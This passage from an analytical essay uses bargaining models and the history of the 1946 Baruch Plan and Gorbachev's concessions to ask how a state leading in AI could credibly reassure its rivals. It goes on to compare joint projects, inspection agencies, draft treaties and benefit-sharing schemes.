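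Suppose the rival is certain that the leader is restrained today but sees a probability p that it will turn aggressive before its advantage arrives. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. It therefore waits only if

p ≤ c / V_B

A rival that expected to lose 10 in a war and 100 from being dominated would tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. Small risks can add up to that quickly. If each change of government had a 3 percent chance of bringing an aggressive turn, the total risk would be about 9 percent after three changes and more than 11 percent after four. If war were more destructive, and the rival expected to lose 50, it would tolerate a risk of up to 50 percent.

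Patell and Guest present this as a way even the tied-hands arrangement can break down, but their own payoffs suggest a more limited conclusion. A penalty of 100 will still restrain a leader that turns aggressive if it values domination at no more than 100. The arrangement fails if a later leader values domination at, say, 150, or if the penalty has lost its force by then.

The 10 percent limit matters most for signals that only provide evidence about the people in office. For example, a government might appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but their successors may have no such record. Continuing diplomacy can help somewhat because it gives the rival newer evidence about the leader's aims, but it cannot show how those aims would change once the leader had overwhelming power.

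### How Gorbachev changed American beliefs

The end of the Cold War is the best-known case in which costly signals seem to have worked. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to convince a very suspicious American government that Soviet aims had changed.

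Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarizes Kydd's evidence, which covers political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials. Gorbachev's proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles had little effect on American beliefs, since they involved little cost or risk. Four later steps had much more influence:

- accepting the American "zero option", under which both sides would give up their intermediate-range missiles
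- withdrawing from Afghanistan
- cutting conventional forces without waiting for the other side to do the same
- accepting the anti-Communist revolutions in Eastern Europe

By the end, most American decision-makers and analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union preferred cooperation to taking advantage of them. This included conservatives such as President Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz. Some observers had noticed the change early. Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, described the Soviet concessions as substantial and Gorbachev's proposals to restructure the two alliances' conventional forces as an even more fundamental departure.

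But the signals did not persuade everyone at once. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, a senior State Department official remained deeply suspicious of Soviet intentions during the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. In December 1988, Gorbachev was ready for rapid arms reductions, but President-elect Bush asked for time to review the issues. The Archive believes this delay lost at least a year of dramatic cuts. Walsh adds that the United States gave little economic aid to the Soviet Union and the new Eastern European governments. He attributes this to domestic politics, since Bush favored much smaller concessions than Congress did and could block larger ones. So a signal can change beliefs without bringing all the cooperation the sender hoped for.

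Foreign policy may not deserve all the credit either, since Gorbachev also freed dissidents and relaxed censorship at home. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic choices are often better than arms reductions at building trust between rivals. Such choices can reveal a state's intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival an opening to exploit.

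### Why the same approach may fail with AI

Kydd's model has two rounds, and in each one both states choose whether to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that any state that cooperates in the first round risks being exploited, but a hostile state also gives up an immediate chance to exploit the other side. First-round choices therefore show whether a state is hostile or benign if the stakes are high enough that a hostile state will not pass up that chance, yet low enough that a benign state will risk cooperating.

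In Yoder and Haynes's example, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type loses 1 if it is exploited and gets nothing if neither side cooperates. Suppose each state initially sees a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. If the first round is worth between 40 and about 67 percent as much as the second, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't, so their actions reveal their types. Below that range, hostile states have a reason to cooperate at first and cheat later.

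An AI leader is likely to be far below the range. Until it has a decisive advantage, it has little opportunity to dominate its rival, so an aggressive leader gives up almost nothing by behaving well. It could also gain much more later than it could take now. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader has no chance to exploit its rival in the first stage, so an aggressive leader loses nothing in that stage by imitating a restrained one.

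Gorbachev's situation was different because the Soviet Union was not about to gain overwhelming power over the United States, so a hostile Soviet leader would have had much less reason to make large concessions and wait. The United States could also have recovered from misjudging Soviet intentions, since it still had its nuclear arsenal and could have rearmed if hard-liners had overthrown Gorbachev. A state facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage might have no chance to correct such a mistake.

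Reassurance also seems to work less well in practice than in Kydd's model. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as predicted. But they cooperated less often than predicted, and low initial trust was a serious obstacle, even though in Kydd's theory the right stakes can overcome it.

Gorbachev's concessions provided evidence about his own aims, and they also limited what a later, more hostile Soviet government could do. A successor could not have used missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed, and would have had to send troops back into countries they had left. An AI leader could do something comparable by giving up some of its control over the technology before its advantage became decisive.

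## Putting the technology under international control, from 1946 to AI

In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the United States proposed putting atomic technology under international control. An international authority would have taken over the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry, including the American plants, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

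*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the original design. Five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why inspectors were not enough

The consultants first considered the simplest plan, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to catch violators, and unanimously concluded that it offered no prospect of security. Atomic power and atomic bombs require many of the same materials and plants. A country could run a lawful plant for years and then convert it to making bombs, and its neighbors would have only its promise not to. The consultants expected fear of this to lead countries to start secret programs of their own.

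Inspection also had practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists were working, which Americans would probably resent as much as anyone. Few able scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and might not recognize a plant that worked on a new principle.

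### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the enrichment plants and the large reactors, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under license, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and building small research reactors.

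Countries could eventually run power stations too, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants thought would be hard to turn into bombs. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

Cheating would be easier to detect under this arrangement because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a country intended to do with a plant. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium meant controlling every later step.

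### Balance in place of trust

The consultants thought that a United Nations guard for the Authority's plants could be little more than a token, so any country could seize the plants on its territory by force. They therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. A seizure would then be an unmistakable warning, and other countries could respond by taking over similar plants within their own borders.

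The consultants understood that because all the important plants were in the United States, other nations had to rely on America's peaceful intentions or start secret programs of their own. In the bargaining model, spreading the plants among countries would have kept any country from suddenly losing power if the arrangement collapsed. Each country would have had less to gain by breaking the agreement, and the others would have had less need to trust its promises.

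The balance would have been imperfect. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a country might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant. With secret preparation it might need much less. If one country had cut its time to eight months and the others still needed 12, it would have led by at least four months. Baruch added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, so the others would have had somewhat longer to catch up. Spreading the plants would also have brought bomb-making capacity to countries that had none.

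There would have been no balance until the new plants were running. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. These assurances made the plan easier to defend in Washington but gave the Soviet Union good reason to dislike it.

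### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented his version of the plan on June 14, 1946. He kept the Authority and the worldwide distribution of plants but changed other parts.

His most conspicuous addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The treaty would set penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet Union relied on its veto because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

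Baruch also specified that control would arrive in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and the penalties were in place. He said that a country giving up winning weapons needed "more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have said the same about giving up its chance to build such weapons, since it would have had only America's word that the last stage would come.

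Zaidi and Dafoe identify two further changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

Some Americans thought the dispute over the veto was irrelevant. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, a UN veto would not stop the other signatories from responding as they chose, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

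### Gromyko's reverse order

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that began with disarmament. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Within three months of the treaty taking effect, countries would have to destroy their existing bombs, which only the United States had. One committee would then organize the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries complied, both under the Security Council and subject to the veto.

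Gromyko had little faith in inspection at first. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing bombs |
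| Next | The Authority takes over mines and plants in stages | Committees share information and oversee compliance |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has | No further disarmament step |
| Who is exposed first | The Soviet Union | The United States |

### The staging problem

Each side's plan required the other to act first and rely on a promise for the rest of the bargain. Wallace compared the talks to a card game. The Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted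 and then abandoned the process, losing little.

Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before learning whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors. American leaders thought they needed the bomb to deter an invasion of Europe, since their postwar army was too small to stop one.

The two risks were not quite equal, because the Soviet Union's first concession would have been permanent, while America's last one would have been partly reversible. Once the Soviet Union had revealed the locations of its mines and laboratories, it could not have made them secret again. The United States could have built more bombs after destroying its stockpile if it still had the plants and the people who knew how.

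An obvious remedy is to exchange many small concessions, so that neither side ever has much to lose from a single betrayal. The consultants' plan allowed for this in the release of information. Acheson's committee described four stages:

1. The United States would explain enough for other governments to judge the plan. This might shorten a determined five-year bomb program by as much as a year.
2. It would share most of the remaining science once governments had set up the Authority.
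3. It would share industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants.
4. It would share the design of the bomb last.

Bombs and inspections are harder to divide into steps. A survey of half a country's mines reassures nobody, because the other half could supply a secret program. Giving up the last few bombs also matters far more than giving up the first few. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so it could not have given them up in many steps. The two sides would also have had to agree on which concessions were equal in value, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is harder when rivals disagree about how powerful each of them is.

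American politics made looser arrangements difficult. In December 1945 a State Department plan allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes omitted key passages about stages from the proposal he presented in Moscow, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

The plan that the commission eventually adopted also let the commission itself decide when a stage was over. Ten of its 12 members had just voted for the American position, so a Soviet official could reasonably have feared that the same majority would keep finding reasons to put off the last stage.

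### The vote of December 1946

The two sides moved closer on inspection that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables from Stalin's papers. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country's position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on November 9. By the end of the year, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make some routine decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment and on an early ban.

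The commission voted ten to none on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Kihss's newspaper report from the meeting, *1946*, called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect. The council asked for a second report in March 1947. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the talks, OSTI's *international control*, the plan had no real chance by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

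### Why the talks failed

Soviet determination to build a bomb is probably the most important explanation. Stalin started a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but he does not think this shows they considered an agreement possible or even desirable. They had reason to criticize the American plan and offer a respectable alternative whatever they expected from the talks. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

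The reason Gromyko gave was that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, Stalin's determination was partly a response to a promise he did not believe, which makes the Soviet explanation for the failure hard to separate from the American one.

The American terms gave Stalin little reason to change his mind. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team would support only a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States. By mid-1946, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials also saw no urgency, because they expected the American monopoly to last for years. The evidence about Stalin's aims suggests that he would have refused even a plan in which the United States gave up something important early, but nobody can be sure, because no one ever offered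 him one.

Secrecy created a problem that better terms might not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants, making a preventive attack easier. It was reasonable to fear such an attack, since several American generals favored using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its facilities. A state can be unable to accept inspections that would help its rival disarm it, even if it sincerely wants an agreement.

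Domestic politics affected the American offer more than it affected the outcome. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch rewrote the consultants' report partly because he did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for it. The public widely believed that a single "atomic secret" kept the Soviet Union from building the bomb, so sharing information looked reckless. These pressures made the offer less attractive to Moscow, but a better envoy would still have faced the same Soviet program and difficulty with inspections.

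Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the talks, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as rough military parity or Stalin's death in 1945. They rely mainly on American sources, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy, but Holloway's work in Stalin's papers points to the same conclusion.

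### What changes when the technology is AI

The consultants' design needed a scarce material to control and plants that a country could not hide or quickly convert. For AI, the partial equivalent is advanced computing chips, which are expensive and specialized, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. The trained model is only a file, so an international body could give every member a copy much more easily than it could build each of them a reactor. But a thief can also copy the file and leave the original in place, so the theft may give no warning.

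Spreading the hardware would be a large undertaking. *The Epoch Brief* puts the U.S. share at 72 percent and China's at 10 percent, so the United States would have to give China roughly 43 percent of its own stock to make the two equal. The owners are mostly private companies, whereas governments controlled atomic technology in its early decades.

Even a fair division might not stay fair. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which its added value levels off. Two countries could both feel safe with atomic plants of different sizes, but they might not with different amounts of computing power if the one with more kept pulling ahead.

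### A joint project or an international agency

One proposal is for governments to build the most advanced AI together, so that they have no reason to race. The partners would own the models jointly, but the chips have to be in some country, and its government could send troops to seize them as easily as any government could have in 1946. If the project's only site were in the United States, China would have to rely on American restraint, much as the Soviet Union would have had to until the Authority built plants elsewhere.

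The partners could follow the consultants and put comparable data centers and copies of the models in several countries. If one host seized its site, the others would still have theirs. But this would also make it easier to leave the project, because a member with its own data center and copy of the model could continue alone, using everything its researchers had learned. If only one host had the model, the other members would lose almost everything by leaving, but they would have no protection against the host. A joint project between rivals would have to accept one of these dangers or find a technical way to avoid both.

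An international agency could instead take over all the largest data centers and license smaller uses, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done with reactors. It would have trouble separating safe work from dangerous work. The consultants could do this for reactors because a small reactor cannot produce enough material for a bomb. But a general-purpose AI model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an attacker find them in someone else's. The agency would also need to employ leading researchers to recognize new dangers, and they currently work for the companies it would take over.

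A weaker agency could inspect the data centers without owning them. It would somewhat resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees national nuclear programs and offers help with peaceful technology to countries that accept restraint. States and companies would keep their chips and models and could expel the inspectors. The agency could raise the alarm, but other countries would have gained no means of responding.

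### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject a joint project because they think nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align very advanced AI with human values. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

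The draft agreement would prohibit training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

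The member states would locate their existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories produced them, but no international body would own the chips or the models. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

A small country that stayed out could face sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, action to disrupt its AI development. The same threats would be much less effective against the two leaders, the United States and China. If either left, the agreement would probably collapse, because the other would have little reason to keep holding back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

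A host that decided to break the agreement could also move quickly. Suppose a government took control of a monitored site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. The government could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in less than three hours and complete a run 100 times larger in under 12 days, though it would still need the data, code and researchers to make good use of the machines. Baruch's 12 months would have given other countries much longer to respond. Even if monitors detected the AI violation immediately, their warning might come too late unless their governments had already agreed on what to do.

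Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI, though that may overstate the loss. If each side kept its existing chips, the United States would still be far better placed to resume the race should the agreement fail. The consultants made the same point about atomic plants in 1946 to reassure Americans, and China could object to this advantage as the Soviet Union did. A staged plan would have to deal with it early. Scher and colleagues include a gradual path to the full agreement but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

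### Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control. The Soviet Union faced a similar dilemma over inspections, but AI inspections would expose much more of the economy.

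One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might agree on verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or safety protocols. Rivals could then monitor each other's military systems without searching every commercial data center. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and exclude other suppliers from valuable markets.

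Each state and company would keep its own models and chips. The risk of losing customers may be enough to keep most companies in the cartel, but a government that thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage would care much less about that risk. The standards alone would not stop it from taking over its companies' civilian systems and using them for war. The cartel could prevent misunderstandings about ordinary military AI, but a rival that fears domination by a much stronger state also needs some protection in case that state ignores the rules.

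### What governments and the United Nations proposed in 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international oversight of AI but has not proposed international ownership. In September 2026 he warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The framework would include independent oversight. He suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

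The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants to build this cooperation through two existing UN bodies, a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

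Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants at the summit had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would give poorer countries basic computing power but would do little to balance the United States against China. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement in September that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

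Guterres's framework would be much easier to negotiate than the 1946 plan, because it would leave the models and chips with their present owners. Governments could use common tests to learn whether a system was likely to help terrorists or escape human control, but they would learn much less about what the leading state intended to do with a system that worked perfectly. Barnard and colleagues rejected inspection alone for a similar reason, because it left the dangerous plants in national hands and gave other countries only a promise. If a country broke the rules, the Security Council would have the same difficulty as in 1946, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

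## Paying rivals with money, access and know-how

A leader that keeps control of its AI can still share what the technology produces with other countries. How much this would reassure a rival depends on what the leader shares and how easily it could stop.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identify three things a leading state could share: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished AI systems, or the money those systems earn. Their study, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is mostly about helping poorer countries. They also consider a United States so dominant that it offers competing states limited benefits, to reassure them that it will respect their basic economic and security interests. They expect such programs to face greater political and security difficulties.

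### What the leader hands over in each form

A leader could share money by taxing its AI companies and paying other governments, by contributing to an international fund, or by giving away shares in those companies. The recipient can spend cash on anything, including chips and weapons. It keeps past payments, but the leader can stop future ones, and the leader's voters may want that. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid. Shares would pay dividends without a new vote each year, but the leader's government could freeze them, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

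Access to finished systems can be temporary or permanent. When people use a model through an app or a programming interface, it runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The provider may also be able to read what users ask, so a rival's ministries and arms makers would be reluctant to rely on the service. If the provider lets people download the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), they can keep running it on their own machines whatever the provider later decides.

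Development resources are computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. A provider can immediately cut off a rival's access to the provider's computers. Chips in the rival's own data centers would keep working for years, although the supplier could refuse to sell newer ones. The provider can't take back training methods once foreign engineers have learned them. Dennis and colleagues note that these resources depend on one another, so a country without engineers gains little from a shipment of chips. China has the engineers, so extra chips would probably strengthen it more than they would most countries.

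| What the leader gives | Who can stop it | Effect on the rival's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | The leader, before the next payment | Small, unless the sums are large enough to buy chips or weapons |
| Shares in AI companies | The leader's government, by freezing them | Much the same as regular payments |
| Use of models on the provider's computers | The provider or its government, at once | Raises output, but the provider can block military uses it detects |
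| Downloaded models | Nobody | A permanent gain, though newer models will overtake it |
| Time on the provider's computers | The provider or its government, at once | Helps the rival train models while the access lasts |
| Chips in the rival's own data centers | Nobody, though the leader can end new sales | Large, for as long as the chips remain competitive |
| Training methods | Nobody | Lasting |

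### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Benefit sharing starts to become power sharing when a gift helps the rival resist the leader. Even money can do this, because a rival can use a large enough sum to build military strength.

A benefit that the leader can cut off does little to solve the commitment problem. In the earlier bargaining example, a promise of cheap access to AI would leave the rival's later chance of winning a war at 0.15, so the leader could reduce the benefits until they were worth only 0.05 per period. If chips or know-how kept the rival's chance at about 0.32, the leader would have to keep giving the rival about 0.22 per period, enough to make waiting as good as fighting for the rival.

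Benefits may even weaken the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the provider could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed its policies. In the example, suppose losing these services would raise the rival's cost of a later war from 0.1 to 0.15 per period. War would then be worth nothing to the rival, so the leader could stop paying the rival. A cautious rival might therefore refuse a generous offer of access, or accept it only while keeping its own AI industry running.

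Power sharing protects the recipient but creates dangers for everyone else. A government with powerful AI on its own soil could use it to develop weapons or watch its citizens, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues point out that some kinds of AI are practically impossible to recall once they are widely available, even if a serious safety problem appears.

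Some transfers fall between the two because they mainly help the rival defend itself. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. It could also share AI tools that spot disease outbreaks or fix flaws in software. But software tools can also help attackers, and very good missile defenses could make a state more willing to strike first because it would be less afraid of retaliation.

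The leader could also try to avoid broken promises by paying everything in advance. In the example, the rival can count on only 0.45 from all later periods combined, so the leader would have to give it 2.55 at the start to match the 3.0 it expects from war. That is more than two and a half times what both sides together earn in a period. The leader would then have to trust the rival not to take the money and attack anyway.

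### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. In a conference paper with the same title, O'Keefe (2020) defines these as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs that transform the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, reduce any harm done by the AI that earned the profits.

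The company would start donating only when its annual profits passed a threshold, such as 1 percent of world economic output, which would be more than $1 trillion. A trust, an international body or an independent charity could distribute the money.

A company that promises early to share such profits, while it still thinks them unlikely, gives up little and gains some goodwill at once. Companies may also find it easier to agree on fair terms before they know which of them will win. But as the profits become more likely, a company will probably face more pressure to break the promise, because its shareholders then have much more to lose if it is kept. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to pay if the promise were legally binding from the start.

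OpenAI's history shows that a company can abandon a commitment to share its profits. The company originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a nonprofit that could distribute it. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was reportedly planning to give up this arrangement to attract investors, and OpenAI did so that October. No other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

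Even with a binding clause, the leading state could stop a company's payments to a rival state. The company would answer to the leading state's courts, and that state's legislature could change the law or forbid payments to an adversary. The clause could make it harder for a company to keep the gains from AI for itself, but it would do little to restrain the government that a rival fears most.

### The offers in two essays of 2024

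In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed two offers to other countries. The one in *IV. The Project* is for a broad group of countries, including some non-democracies. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against these countries. In return, the countries would not build superintelligence themselves, would make safety commitments, and would accept limits on uses of AI with military potential. Aschenbrenner compares this to Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two main programs for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

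In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win the race. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. He thinks they would accept because they would know they had lost. The offer is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort.

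China would have to decide whether to attack before it received this offer. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be tremendous at the beginning. Once the American lead is decisive, that danger has largely passed, and China has little means of enforcing the deal. The United States could announce the terms years in advance, but China would have reason to doubt that promise. Aschenbrenner favors waiting because he thinks an earlier arms control agreement would be unstable, since either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. Even if he is right, that does not make the later promise more believable.

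Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips, and use that lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support. This would increasingly isolate the adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is against America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

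Amodei has since focused on what to withhold. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he wrote that the models made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", which the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted in its interview with him. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). These statements fit his original plan, which included denying chips to adversaries. But a Chinese official who heard them would have good reason to think the pressure was coming first and the benefits much later.

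American policy has not followed Aschenbrenner's plan either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his essays with events up to May 2026. It found substantial support for his forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but the political changes he proposed had mostly not happened or had gone into reverse. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, did not match the strict security response he had expected.

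Both men would share benefits with rivals but keep the most powerful systems in the hands of the leader and its allies. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organization Forethought, proposes a similar arrangement. Countries outside the project would receive shares in it and other benefits if they were in good standing, and would lose all AI-related trade if they were not. A rival would have to rely on the members to judge its standing fairly. A separate Forethought note on AGI and world government argues that countries left out of such a project should receive credible reassurance as well as major benefits. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, goes further and recommends sharing some power over the most capable systems with rival countries and companies.

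### Whether abundance would remove the reason to fight

If AI makes the world much richer, even a small share of its output could be worth more to a rival than anything it could win today. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario "AI 2027", has proposed that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and spread its benefits broadly. Even with that slowdown, output could double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

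The bargaining example can show how much growth would be enough. Suppose that peace multiplies output by G after the first period, while a war would prevent any growth. The rival receives the whole income of 1 in the first period and 5 percent of the larger output in every later one. With the same discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth

1 + 0.45G

to the rival. War is still worth 3.0, so the rival prefers peace if output grows about 4.4-fold. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in a little over two years, and one that grew by 30 percent a year would take almost six. At 3 percent, it would take about 50 years. The formula treats the growth as arriving all at once, so a slower rise would have to go further to be worth as much.

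This result is encouraging, but it depends on war stopping the growth. A rival that won might also get the better technology. Suppose output would double even after a war, and the cost of fighting grew along with it. War would then be worth 5.7 to the rival, and peace would have to multiply output more than tenfold to match it. If war did not slow growth at all, abundance would make the problem worse. With tenfold growth in either case, war would be worth 27.3 and peace only 5.5. A real war over AI would probably destroy many chip factories and data centers, so the first case is likely closer to the truth.

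The argument also fails if the leader becomes strong enough to leave the rival with nothing. In the example, this happens once the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.1, because it would then lose at least as much from a war as it gained. Peace would be worth 1 to the rival however much the economy grew, so growth could not raise that value to 3.0. A rival facing a decisive strategic advantage has to worry about this case in particular.

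Abundance might also help by shrinking the share of output that a leader has to give up, and this is probably the best reason to think it would make peace easier. The rival needs 0.22 in each later period, which is 22 percent of the original output but only 0.22 percent of an output 100 times larger. A leader with even a slight wish to keep its word, or a slight concern for the other country's people, might give that up without much regret.

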